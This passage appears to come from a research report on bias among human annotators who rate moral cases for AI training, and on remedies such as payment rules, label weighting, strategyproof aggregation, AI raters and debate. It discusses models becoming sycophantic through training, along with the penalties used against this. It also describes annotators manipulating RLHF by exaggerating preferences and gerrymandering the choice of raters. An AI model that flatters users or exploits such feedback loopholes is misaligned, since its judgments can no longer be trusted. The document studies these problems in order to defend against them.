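| "People tend to excuse a wrong that benefits them or people like them, usually without noticing. Judge the conduct by the same rule whoever gained from it." Two true-or-false questions follow. | A similar lesson removed the gap in ratings in one of two studies. |
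| "Before you read the case, write one sentence on what would make it fair for someone to keep another person's deposit." | In Batson's experiments, self-awareness made people fairer only if they already had a standard in mind. |
| "Read both people's accounts. Some details about them are hidden for now." | Advisers gave less biased advice when they assessed the evidence before learning their stake. |
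| "Imagine that you are equally likely to be either person. If you think an act is wrong whoever benefits, you can still say so." | The exercise reversed older people's self-serving preference about ventilators. The second sentence is meant to limit its effect on moral theory. |
| "Write down the best reason for choosing the answer you like less." | Listing weaknesses in their own case reduced people's bias in a simulated lawsuit. |
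| "Choose an answer. You cannot change this choice later." | The first judgment is on record before the stake appears. |
| "Now read the hidden details and choose again. If your choice has changed, name the detail that changed it." | Annotators can use relevant knowledge, and the developer can see what it changed. |

The developer should use the first choice by default and the second only when the annotator names a detail that outsiders also consider relevant.

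Correct answers to the true-or-false questions do not show that the lesson is working. At least 93% of participants answered each question correctly in the study by Lu and colleagues where the lesson succeeded, and at least 95% did in the one where it failed. The developer needs to compare ratings given with and without the instruction, both by people who have a stake and by people who do not. If the original bias is 0.25 standard deviations, the developer needs about 500 people in each of these four groups to show that the instruction removes it.

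The instruction can also make annotators too cautious to condemn anyone. To check for this, the developer can include cases with obvious answers, such as a landlord who invents damage and one who charges for a window the tenant admits breaking. If annotators start rating these two landlords alike, a smaller gap between groups is not an improvement.

If annotators can guess the hidden details, the blinding has failed. To check, the developer can ask them after their first choice whether the case was about a flat or a van. If both are equally common, annotators who cannot tell will be right about half the time, so 80% correct would mean that the disguised case reveals too much. Another warning sign is that annotators who let out flats switch towards the landlord after seeing the details, while outsiders who see the same details do not.

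The developer can test whether the "equally likely" step is changing people's moral standards by adding it to cases in which no annotator has a stake. Those ratings have no self-interest to remove, so if the step shifts them, it has some other effect and the developer should drop it.

The effect of the warning may also wear off. Participants in the experiments read it minutes before giving their ratings, whereas an annotator may see it hundreds of times. If the gap between the ratings of annotators with and without a stake is small in the first week but returns to its old size by the sixth, repeating the warning is unlikely to help, and the developer should rely on hiding the stake.

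## Paying annotators for honest moral judgments

A developer can change what earns annotators money as well as what they read. Paid annotators usually gain nothing from reaching a particular moral verdict, but they gain from working quickly, agreeing with whoever checks their work and guessing what the client wants. Some payment rules make careless or insincere answers less profitable, even on questions with no answer key. These rules are much less effective against self-serving verdicts that annotators sincerely believe.

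### Pay, checks and dismissals

Pay varies widely. Recruiters have offered lawyers $400 an hour to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the non-profit TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour. The organisers found respondents through social media and workers' own networks, so people with complaints may be overrepresented.

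About 69% of the respondents had to keep to an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. One rater said that a task estimated at five minutes paid for five minutes even if it took ten. At $15 an hour, such a task pays $1.25, so an annotator who spends ten minutes on a hard moral case earns $7.50 an hour.

Only 14% of respondents found their employer's performance standards completely clear. Employers had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, usually without pay. A former worker for the vendor Outlier said the company treated subjective projects as objective. A reviewer without the relevant expertise had marked down an answer in the worker's own field, and managers recommended doing more tasks to raise the average instead of handling appeals properly.

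Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that vendors have dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using a chatbot to do their work. One contractor said this was almost the only offence that gets people removed immediately. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and are told not to reveal to annotators what made them suspicious. An annotator whose moral verdicts consistently favour landlords would show none of these signs.

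Many annotators also work for contractors rather than for the company that uses their ratings. The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers employed by seven to ten contractors. Annotators who think their instructions are unfair may find it hard to object. The German development agency GIZ (2026) says that non-disclosure agreements routinely stop data workers from reporting harms. The research organisation SOMO describes a platform that made workers give up their right to collective legal action.

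### Which pressures favour a conclusion

Time limits give annotators a motive to save effort. An annotator hurrying through a dispute between a landlord and a tenant wants to decide quickly, whichever side wins. Haste can still produce labels that favor one side, for example if the landlord's account comes first and the annotator stops reading after it. A developer can check for this by reversing the order of the accounts. If the order caused the bias, the labels should then favor the other side.

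An annotator who fears a bad review has a motive to give a particular answer, but that answer may favour the landlord in one dispute and the tenant in the next. Guessing what the client wants is more dangerous because it can bias everyone on a project in the same direction. If reviewers keep rejecting answers that criticise users, annotators will learn to choose forgiving ones. Some will privately disagree with those answers, and others may persuade themselves that they are better.

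The job itself can also give annotators a stake in a question. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 52% of workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. These workers have something to lose if a model learns that it is fine for a company to replace its staff with AI.

A few annotators sabotage the work. One contractor told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, and doubted that it mattered much because hundreds of other people were rating too. Choosing at random saves effort, but picking the worst answer requires reading the answers first. Picking the worst is misreporting rather than motivated reasoning, because the contractor knows the label is false.

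### Fixed pay and accuracy bonuses

With fixed pay, an annotator earns the same whatever they answer. Payment per item and hourly wages with strict time limits both reward speed. An hourly wage without a time limit rewards neither speed nor care.

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, paid 307 people £4.50 to label images and offered some of them another £3 for accurate work. The bonus improved accuracy by about 3%, while giving annotators clear rules instead of vague standards improved it by 14%. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard. The group with both rules and the bonus was the most accurate, but took 32% longer than the group with neither.

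Image labels have right answers, so the result may not carry over to moral ratings. But clear rules could have an extra benefit for moral ratings, because they leave annotators less room to choose a convenient principle. An annotator who reads that "a landlord may charge only for damage beyond normal wear" cannot easily decide that landlords deserve compensation for their trouble. However, whoever wrote the rule has then made the important moral judgment, and may also have a stake in the outcome.

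### Test questions with known answers

Developers can hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones and pay a bonus to annotators who get them right. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these questions should have near-certain answers and look like the other questions.

In one experiment, 90 annotators each compared nine pairs of answers and chose the safer one in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were test questions, and annotators who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 of the annotators, the test questions looked ordinary. Those who passed were right on 92.2% of the other pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. For the other 45, the test questions openly stated which answer to choose, and the corresponding figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

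Test questions therefore seem to identify careful annotators. Whether disguising the questions helps is less clear, because the groups were so small that the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment also cannot show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

Requiring a near-certain answer is a serious limitation for moral feedback because it rules out close questions, which leave the most room for motivated reasoning. An annotator can correctly condemn a landlord who invents damage, earn the bonus, and still favour landlords whenever the evidence is mixed.

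The answer key can also be biased. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took its test questions for a subjective labelling task from examples that annotators had agreed on very strongly. Liu and colleagues chose theirs with a reward model that was more than 99.99% confident in the answer. Either method works if the earlier judges were impartial, but if they shared a bias, the developer would be paying new annotators to reproduce it.

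A developer can make test questions more useful by writing them in matched pairs, with the landlord clearly at fault in one case and the tenant in the other. A careless annotator should get both kinds wrong about equally often. An annotator who mostly fails when the landlord is at fault may be biased enough to misjudge even clear cases.

### Audits and repeated questions

Instead of writing test questions, a company can have experts check a sample of each annotator's labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large that sample would have to be. On three of four preference datasets, experts would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels to distinguish a careful annotator from a less careful one with reasonable confidence. The sample is so large because many comparisons are close, and careful people often disagree about them.

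They propose asking annotators some questions twice. If an annotator takes care on a fraction η of items and answers the rest at random, the probability that two answers to the same question match is:

P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here δ measures how much a careful person wavers. It should be close to zero on clear questions, but the 20% switching rate estimated earlier for controversial kidney cases corresponds to a δ of 0.4. An annotator who always took care would then match 80% of the time, and one who took care on half the items would match 65%. An annotator who automatically sided with the landlord would match every time and earn the largest bonus. A developer should therefore base such bonuses only on clear cases.

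The form of the bonus also matters, because an all-or-nothing bonus lets annotators aim for just enough care to pass. Liu and colleagues prove that under such a bonus, the company's loss from not seeing annotators' effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of labels it checks. If pay rises steadily with the score, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Checking 400 labels instead of 100 would therefore cut the loss by about 56% with the all-or-nothing bonus and 75% with steadily rising pay. But they assume that bad labels are random, so their result does not apply to annotators who lean in one direction.

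### Bonuses for agreement and peer prediction

When there is no answer key, a company can compare annotators with each other. The simplest rule is to pay a bonus for matching a colleague's answer, but this rewards annotators for guessing the majority view.

Suppose annotators judge whether a landlord acted acceptably, and they all expect 25% of annotators to say "acceptable" before they read the case. Someone who then finds the conduct acceptable raises that estimate to 40%, because their own reaction is evidence of how others will react. Someone who finds it unacceptable lowers the estimate to 20%. If each annotator earns $1 for matching a randomly chosen colleague, the first person expects to earn 40 cents by answering honestly and 60 cents by lying.

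Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, solves this problem in theory. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains, it pays annotators according to how well their answers predict a colleague's. In the example, the company would treat "acceptable" as a forecast that the colleague has a 40% chance of saying "acceptable", and "unacceptable" as a forecast that this chance is 20%. It could pay $1 minus the squared error of the forecast. The table shows what someone who finds the conduct acceptable would expect to earn.

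| Payment rule | Answers "acceptable" (honest) | Answers "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for matching a colleague | 40 cents | 60 cents |
| Peer prediction, honest colleagues | 76 cents | 72 cents |
| Peer prediction, colleagues who always say "unacceptable" | 84 cents | 96 cents |

If colleagues are honest, honesty pays best even for someone who expects to be in the minority. But if everyone says "unacceptable" without reading the case, they each earn 96 cents, compared with an average of 82 cents when everyone is honest. Peer prediction also fails if an annotator's reaction doesn't help predict how colleagues will react, and the company has to know the 40% and 20% figures in advance.

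*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer prediction game and could see what each combination of answers would pay. The workers soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more, while people with no incentive to be truthful gave more honest reports. But telling the truth took no effort in this game, so peer prediction might do better where people need a reason to read carefully.

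*Carrot and Stick* (2024), a theoretical paper, proposes a payment rule for comparisons that is meant to fix these weaknesses. Under this rule, annotators who all answer honestly earn at least as much as they would with any other strategy that they all adopt and stick to. They can still earn the same amount if they all reverse their answers.

Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that under most such rules, honesty gives the best score only on average. That may not be enough if a vendor gives a bonus only to annotators above a certain score, because a dishonest strategy with a lower average score could have a better chance of reaching it. They propose a rule for questions with two possible answers under which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given score.

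### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a method that does not require the company to know in advance how opinions are related. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

information score = ln(actual frequency / predicted frequency)

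The predicted frequency is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose 40% of annotators call the landlord's conduct "acceptable" where the group predicted 25%, and 60% call it "unacceptable" where the group predicted 75%. The scores are:

- "acceptable": ln(0.40/0.25) ≈ 0.47
- "unacceptable": ln(0.60/0.75) ≈ −0.22

The minority answer therefore earns more than the majority answer. Annotators get a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions, which gives them a reason to predict carefully. This score is zero for a perfect prediction and about −0.05 for someone who predicted 25% and 75% here.

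The scoring rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who finds the conduct acceptable will usually expect that view to be more common than other people predict, and so expects a positive score for reporting it. Prelec shows that truthful answers maximise the expected score even for people who believe they are in the minority.

The proof assumes that people start with the same expectations, learn from their own opinions in the same way and belong to a large group. Annotators also have to trust a formula that few of them will check. A developer could tell them that honest answers earn the most, but their trust may fade once some of them lose money by answering honestly, as 60% would in the example.

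### Annotators who want to change the model

People who design payment rules usually assume that annotators care only about money and effort. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that annotators may also be strategic or ideologically motivated. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) and *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describe how someone can gain influence over a model by misreporting preferences.

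Suppose nine annotators side with the tenant in 40% of comparisons, and a tenth annotator thinks 60% would be right. If the tenth annotator answers honestly, the average is 42%. Always siding with the tenant would raise the average to 46%, which is closer to the 60% that annotator wants. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues that annotators can manipulate RLHF by changing how often they choose each answer. The paper adds that this advantage disappears in the limiting case where each annotator always gives the same answer to the same comparison, because annotators can then change only which side they choose, not how strongly they seem to prefer it.

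According to the economics survey, Kleine Buening and colleagues found a trade-off between annotators' incentive to be honest and the quality of the final model. To keep annotators honest, a bonus has to be worth more to them than their influence over the model. A few cents may be enough for someone with a mild opinion about deposits, but probably not for someone who believes that AI is about to take their job.

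### Honest reports of a biased belief

Suppose an annotator who lets out flats has sincerely convinced himself that the landlord acted acceptably. Peer prediction and the truth serum are designed to make him report that belief. If he suspected he was biased and reported the opposite verdict to compensate, he would expect to earn less. These rules can therefore reduce lying, and perhaps carelessness, but they cannot correct a belief distorted by self-interest.

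The truth serum might pay extra for a shared bias. Suppose 25% of impartial annotators would call the landlord's conduct acceptable, and everyone predicts 25%. If a common stake raises the actual share to 40% without anyone noticing, the biased answer is more common than predicted, so it earns 0.47. This could easily happen, since the library experiment suggested that people may not foresee how a stake affects judgment.

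If annotators instead expect their colleagues to be self-serving, the effect reverses. If they predict that 50% will answer "acceptable" and only 40% do, that answer scores −0.22. The score depends on whether people overestimate or underestimate the bias, not on whether the landlord was right. An answer can also be surprisingly common because many annotators know something relevant that others do not expect them to know, and a developer cannot distinguish these cases using the scores alone.

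A developer can still use the payments to learn why annotators disagree. If the gap between landlords' judgments and those of other annotators shrinks when honest reporting pays, some of the original gap probably came from misreporting or lack of effort. If the gap stays the same, sincere belief is a more likely explanation, but the belief may come from experience as well as from self-interest.

### Whether accuracy pay improves reasoning

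Money may affect what people believe as well as what they report. Someone who can earn a bonus for being right may read more carefully, look for contrary evidence and change their mind, which fits Kunda's account of accuracy goals. The annotators who took longest in the image experiment were also the most accurate. Among crowd workers who checked political statements in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), the more biased groups tended to finish faster, which is consistent with haste making bias worse.

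That last finding is only a correlation, and the groups differed in more than speed. The self-interest experiments found no consistent sign that time pressure increases bias. More importantly, people who had a side in the simulated lawsuit and the auditing experiments were still biased when they were rewarded for accuracy. The bias might have been larger without the rewards, but a developer should not expect a bonus to remove it.

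Paying annotators for accuracy requires a correct answer to check their judgments against, and no measurement can show whether, for example, a landlord wronged a tenant. If the developer pays them to agree with its own verdict, they will work harder to find out what the developer thinks.

A more promising approach is to pay for accuracy about the facts of a case. Annotators could earn a bonus for correctly answering questions about both sides before giving a verdict. In a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, for example, they might be asked what the tenant wrote in an attachment. Annotators who skipped an inconvenient document would then risk losing the bonus. But an annotator could still accept all the facts and then choose a principle that favours landlords.

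A developer could test this by offering the factual bonus to a random half of the landlords and a random half of the other annotators. If the bonus narrows the gap between landlords' and other annotators' verdicts, neglected facts explain part of that gap. If both groups' factual answers improve but the gap stays the same, paying more for reading is unlikely to close it.

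## Correcting ratings after they are collected

Some biased labels will remain despite any instructions or payment rules, so developers also need ways to deal with them afterwards. They can give suspect labels less weight, penalise answers for agreeing with the user, or combine annotators' preferences so that nobody gains by exaggerating. They can also have an AI do some of the rating, or have two AIs argue the case before a human judge. Most of these methods need outside information, such as which labels are biased or which users are in the wrong, and can make a model worse if that information is mistaken. Nobody has tested any of them on judges with a personal stake in a moral verdict.

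### Giving suspect labels less weight

A standard reward model treats every label as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead give each label its own weight, w, in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula is the usual one when w is 1. If w is close to 0, it predicts roughly even odds whatever the scores are, so the label has little effect on them.

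To set the weight, the researchers first ask a language model how likely it is that the judge's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as relying too much on the first number mentioned. For their larger dataset, they check this detector on 20 examples of each bias and reverse its scores for any bias that it gets systematically backwards. If D is the resulting probability of bias, the weight is:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

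Here θ is the probability at which the weight falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. The researchers choose both by trying different values on questions with known answers. They then train a reward model on the weighted labels and use it to train a language model.

With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with a 20% chance of bias gets a weight of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05. The detector has to separate biased labels clearly from sound ones. If biased labels outnumber sound ones by three to one, the sound answer gets the higher score only if each sound label weighs more than three times as much as each biased one. Probabilities of 40% and 60% would give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, a ratio of about 2.7, which is not quite enough.

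Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 multiple-choice problems designed to trigger cognitive biases. They simulated the annotators and made three-quarters of the labels favour the biased answer. A model trained with the weights answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the same model before training and less than 2% for models trained with a fixed weight. When five-sixths of the labels were biased, the weighted model answered correctly 53.5% of the time.

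These gains depended heavily on how well the detector recognised each bias. Compared with a fixed weight, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time. The researchers also added random errors to the detector's scores and recalculated the weights, which still helped more than they hurt. They did not train new models with these weights.

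Self-interest would be harder to detect than these biases. The method looks for signs of bias in the chosen answer, but a forgiving answer about reading a partner's messages is the same text whether the user or a stranger chose it. Suppose 60 of 100 disinterested strangers prefer the forgiving answer. If the detector classifies that choice as self-serving and gives it a weight of 0.3, the 60 labels count as 18, and the blunt answer wins with 40. A developer could give the detector data on what each judge stood to gain, but would still have no known correct answers to use in choosing k and θ.

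Giving less weight to everyone with a stake in the answer works only if some labels come from people without one. If all the labels on a question come from users judging their own conduct, reducing every weight equally leaves the split between the answers unchanged.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes another way to weight users' labels. Users compare answers from two models, one known to be better, and those who tend to choose the better model's answers get more weight. This should identify attentive users, but an attentive user can still favor answers that say they did nothing wrong.

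### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues, whose theorems describe how training amplifies a lead in score, also propose a way to stop it. They leave the labels alone and change the reward on questions where the user is wrong:

corrected reward = r(y) − λA(y)

A(y) is 1 if answer y agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. The smallest sufficient penalty is:

λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)}

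β is the optimisation pressure. m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. If training would not make agreement more common, λ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the penalty keeps agreement exactly as common as it was in the base model. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that meet this limit, the result is the closest to the one that ordinary training would produce. The penalty also leaves the ranking among agreeing answers unchanged, so training can still favour the clearer or more accurate ones.

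Returning the model to its starting point does not undo the bias. In the earlier example of the skipped wedding, if all the raters have a stake, λ equals the affirming answer's lead of 0.195. The share of affirming answers then returns to 50%, whereas impartial raters would produce 12%. If only half of the raters have a stake, the candid answer still leads, so λ is zero, the penalty has no effect, and the share stays at 37%.

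The penalty is harmful when the developer wrongly decides that the user is at fault. Suppose the user missed the wedding because they were in hospital, and impartial raters prefer the affirming answer by 60 to 40. At a pressure of 5, ordinary training would make 88% of answers affirming. The penalty would hold the share at 50%, so half of the answers would blame someone who did nothing wrong. To avoid this, the developer has to judge who is at fault, which is the kind of moral judgment it didn't trust the raters to make.

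Calculating a separate penalty for every question takes a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single one. The guarantee then holds only on average, and agreement can still rise on some questions while falling too far on others. The developer also needs to detect agreement reliably, which is difficult because users often imply their views and an answer can endorse a view by leaving things out. Training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses.

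Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. This result supports the general approach, but it doesn't show whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the model's other qualities than a cruder one.

### Removing the gain from exaggeration

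Developers can discourage annotators from exaggerating to influence a model by paying bonuses or by changing how they combine the annotators' labels. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* points out that even methods that adjust annotators' weights over time mostly assume honest reports. A rule for combining labels is strategyproof if no annotator can get a result they prefer by misreporting.

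The median is the simplest example of a way to combine ratings that gives annotators no reason to exaggerate. Suppose five annotators think a landlord should return 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90% of a deposit. The average is 52%, and the last annotator can raise it to 54% by answering 100%. The median is 50%, and that annotator could change it only by answering below 50%, which would move it further from what they want. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) notes that, on a single scale like this, the median also minimizes the total distance to the annotators' positions.

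Ratings of language model answers are harder to correct because the answers differ in many ways at once. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that a single strategic annotator can make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly. The annotator overstates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about, which gives them more influence over the features they do care about.

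Full protection against strategic rating can greatly reduce the benefit to annotators. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit to them, or 1% with 100 annotators. The proof builds on a classic voting result that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can be terrible for nearly all voters.

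Their alternative gives up a little protection to avoid most of this loss. It fits a separate reward model to each annotator's labels and calculates a plausible range for how much that annotator cares about each feature of an answer. It then takes the median across annotators for each feature and picks the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

If each annotator labels n comparisons and answers have d features, the possible gain from lying is proportional to √(d/n), ignoring minor terms, so quadrupling the labels per person would halve it. With k annotators, the upper limit on the loss in quality has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and one to k√(d/n). Quadrupling the number of annotators halves the first part but quadruples the second. To keep the second part from growing, each person would have to label 16 times as many comparisons.

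These guarantees assume that each annotator's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, that each person's labels cover a wide enough range of answers, and that training can adjust the features independently. The last assumption fails if a developer cannot make a model warmer without also making it more agreeable. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments with real annotators.

Strategyproof rules also don't correct sincere bias. A median limits the effect of a few people who exaggerate, but if all five annotators let out flats and honestly put the fair refund 20 points lower than they otherwise would, the median falls from 50% to 30%.

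Taking the median also does not protect against someone who chooses raters to get a particular result. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) used people's past ratings to predict who would be strict about which items, then chose the raters for each item accordingly. Everyone's ratings were honest, and the number of ratings per person and per item stayed the same. In one test on the safety of chatbot answers, a model trained on the resulting ratings flagged 72% of new answers as unsafe, compared with 16% when the assignment ignored past ratings. In another test, the share rose only from 0% to 5%. The models learned from average ratings, but choosing the raters could shift a median in the same way. A company with an interest in the result should therefore not choose who rates what, or should at least assign raters at random.

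### AI raters

An AI rater that follows written principles has no money or friendships at stake, but it can still inherit people's biases from its training. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the models were more altruistic than a representative sample of 285 Americans when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. But they had a stronger preference for doing nothing over acting, and most of them tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. A developer should therefore ask an AI rater both whether an act was acceptable and whether it was wrong, and check that the answers are consistent.

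AI raters also seem least reliable where human ratings are most open to bias. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2026) found that models matched people's judgments of real dilemmas only when people largely agreed, so an AI rater is a poor substitute for an impartial panel on close questions. Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared people and models on 500 moral cases and found that the two groups often agreed on the verdict but gave different weight to concerns such as harm, justice and promise-keeping.

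Chun (2026) looked for this problem in 40 AI judges in *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, an audit presented at an ICML workshop. Each judge used the same written rubric to rate 3,032 social media comments on a scale from strongly harmful to strongly supportive of a group. Chun estimated how strongly six moral concerns, such as fairness and purity, predicted people's ratings and each judge's ratings. A judge could fail by reacting too strongly or too weakly to the right concerns, or by reacting to the wrong ones.

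Thirteen of the 40 judges looked well aligned at the median across 50 categories of comment. But 12 of those 13 had at least one category in which they reacted about as strongly as they should have, but to the wrong concerns. This failure is easy to miss in overall agreement scores. Among commercial models, these failures were concentrated in politics.

The figure of 12 out of 13 sounds worse than it is, because a judge with an independent 5% chance of failing each of the 50 categories would have a 92% chance of failing at least one. Chun also lists limits, including that the audit covered only hate speech in English and that its human ratings are not a universal moral standard. The result is a good reason to check AI raters topic by topic, but it doesn't show that they are usually wrong.

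The principles may be a bigger concern, because the people who write them have interests of their own. In the earlier example, a company that buys ratings considers it cheating for freelance raters to use a chatbot secretly. If the company writes this into the principles, the AI rater will apply its view to every case, without the disagreement among raters that might have revealed a problem. A developer can test an AI rater at little cost by swapping the freelancer and the client in thousands of cases, or by having people from both groups draft rival principles, and seeing which verdicts change.

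Developers also need to repeat these tests. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that AI judges could be unusually strict or lenient, as untrained people can, and that providers sometimes changed or withdrew a model without notice. Rating the same cases every month would show whether the standard has changed.

### Debate before judges who already hold a view

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge chooses between them. Proponents hope that each side will expose the other's errors, including ones the judge would like to believe.

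Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics from a pool of 650 candidates. These judges first said whether a claim was true, then questioned either two debaters or one AI consultant over three rounds, and then answered again. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

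| Judges | Debate: before → after | One consultant: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate made both mainstream judges and sceptics about seven points more accurate. They report that debate helped mainstream judges most, but they measure this against working with a consultant, which made mainstream judges less accurate. Mainstream judges finished 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with a consultant. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and could be due to chance.

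The experiment is also a weaker test of whether debate reduces bias than it seems, because sceptics began only about two points less accurate than mainstream judges in the debate sessions. Their general views had apparently not distorted their answers to these claims much, so there was little bias to remove. Debate corrected only a third of the judges who were both wrong and highly confident at the start.

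In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up with 507 people on 10 unfamiliar topics in science and technology. They balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false general belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant made no reliable difference. However, guessing the second time would have given 50% accuracy, and the percentages imply that only about 92 people judged these debates, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing.

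Combining several judges' votes after the debate, with more weight given to confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy. Results were mixed for AI judges weaker than the debaters, and some became less accurate. Debate may therefore not work if a developer replaces the human judge with a cheaper, weaker model.

A judge with a stake in the answer may be harder to persuade than one with a mistaken belief. In the simulated lawsuit, giving both sides the same file did not prevent bias. A good debate could even give a motivated judge better arguments for the answer they wanted. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that the way a side presented its case could shift people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right.

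### Choosing a correction

| Method | Bias addressed | Information needed | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting labels | Biases that a detector can recognise | Which labels are probably biased | Large gains with simulated labels | Discounts honest judgments that look biased |
| Agreement penalty | Growth in agreement during training | Which users are wrong, and which answers agree | Proof, plus tests of a simpler penalty | Blames users who were right |
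| Strategyproof aggregation | Deliberate exaggeration by a few people | Each annotator's preferences about known features | Proof only | Leaves a sincere shared bias in place |
| AI raters | The rater's own stake | Impartial principles and checks on each topic | Audits show uneven agreement with people | Applies one bias to every label |
| Debate | Mistaken beliefs about facts | Two capable debaters and an open-minded judge | Moderate gains in two experiments | Rewards persuasive presentation |

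A developer that knows which judges have a stake should start by collecting some labels from people who have none. Those labels make weighting possible and provide a standard for checking the other methods. If the developer cannot get them, debate is probably safer than a penalty when a case depends on disputed facts, because a person still looks at each case before deciding who was wrong.

Combining methods can correct the same bias twice. If weighting has already removed the affirming answer's scoring advantage, a penalty calculated from the new scores will be zero, but one calculated from the old scores will push the model towards blaming users. The developer should therefore recalculate the penalty after every change to the labels, and should keep the original labels in case a correction is wrong. It should also compare the finished model's answers with the verdicts of uninvolved people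 who have read both sides, using cases that were not used to choose the correction.
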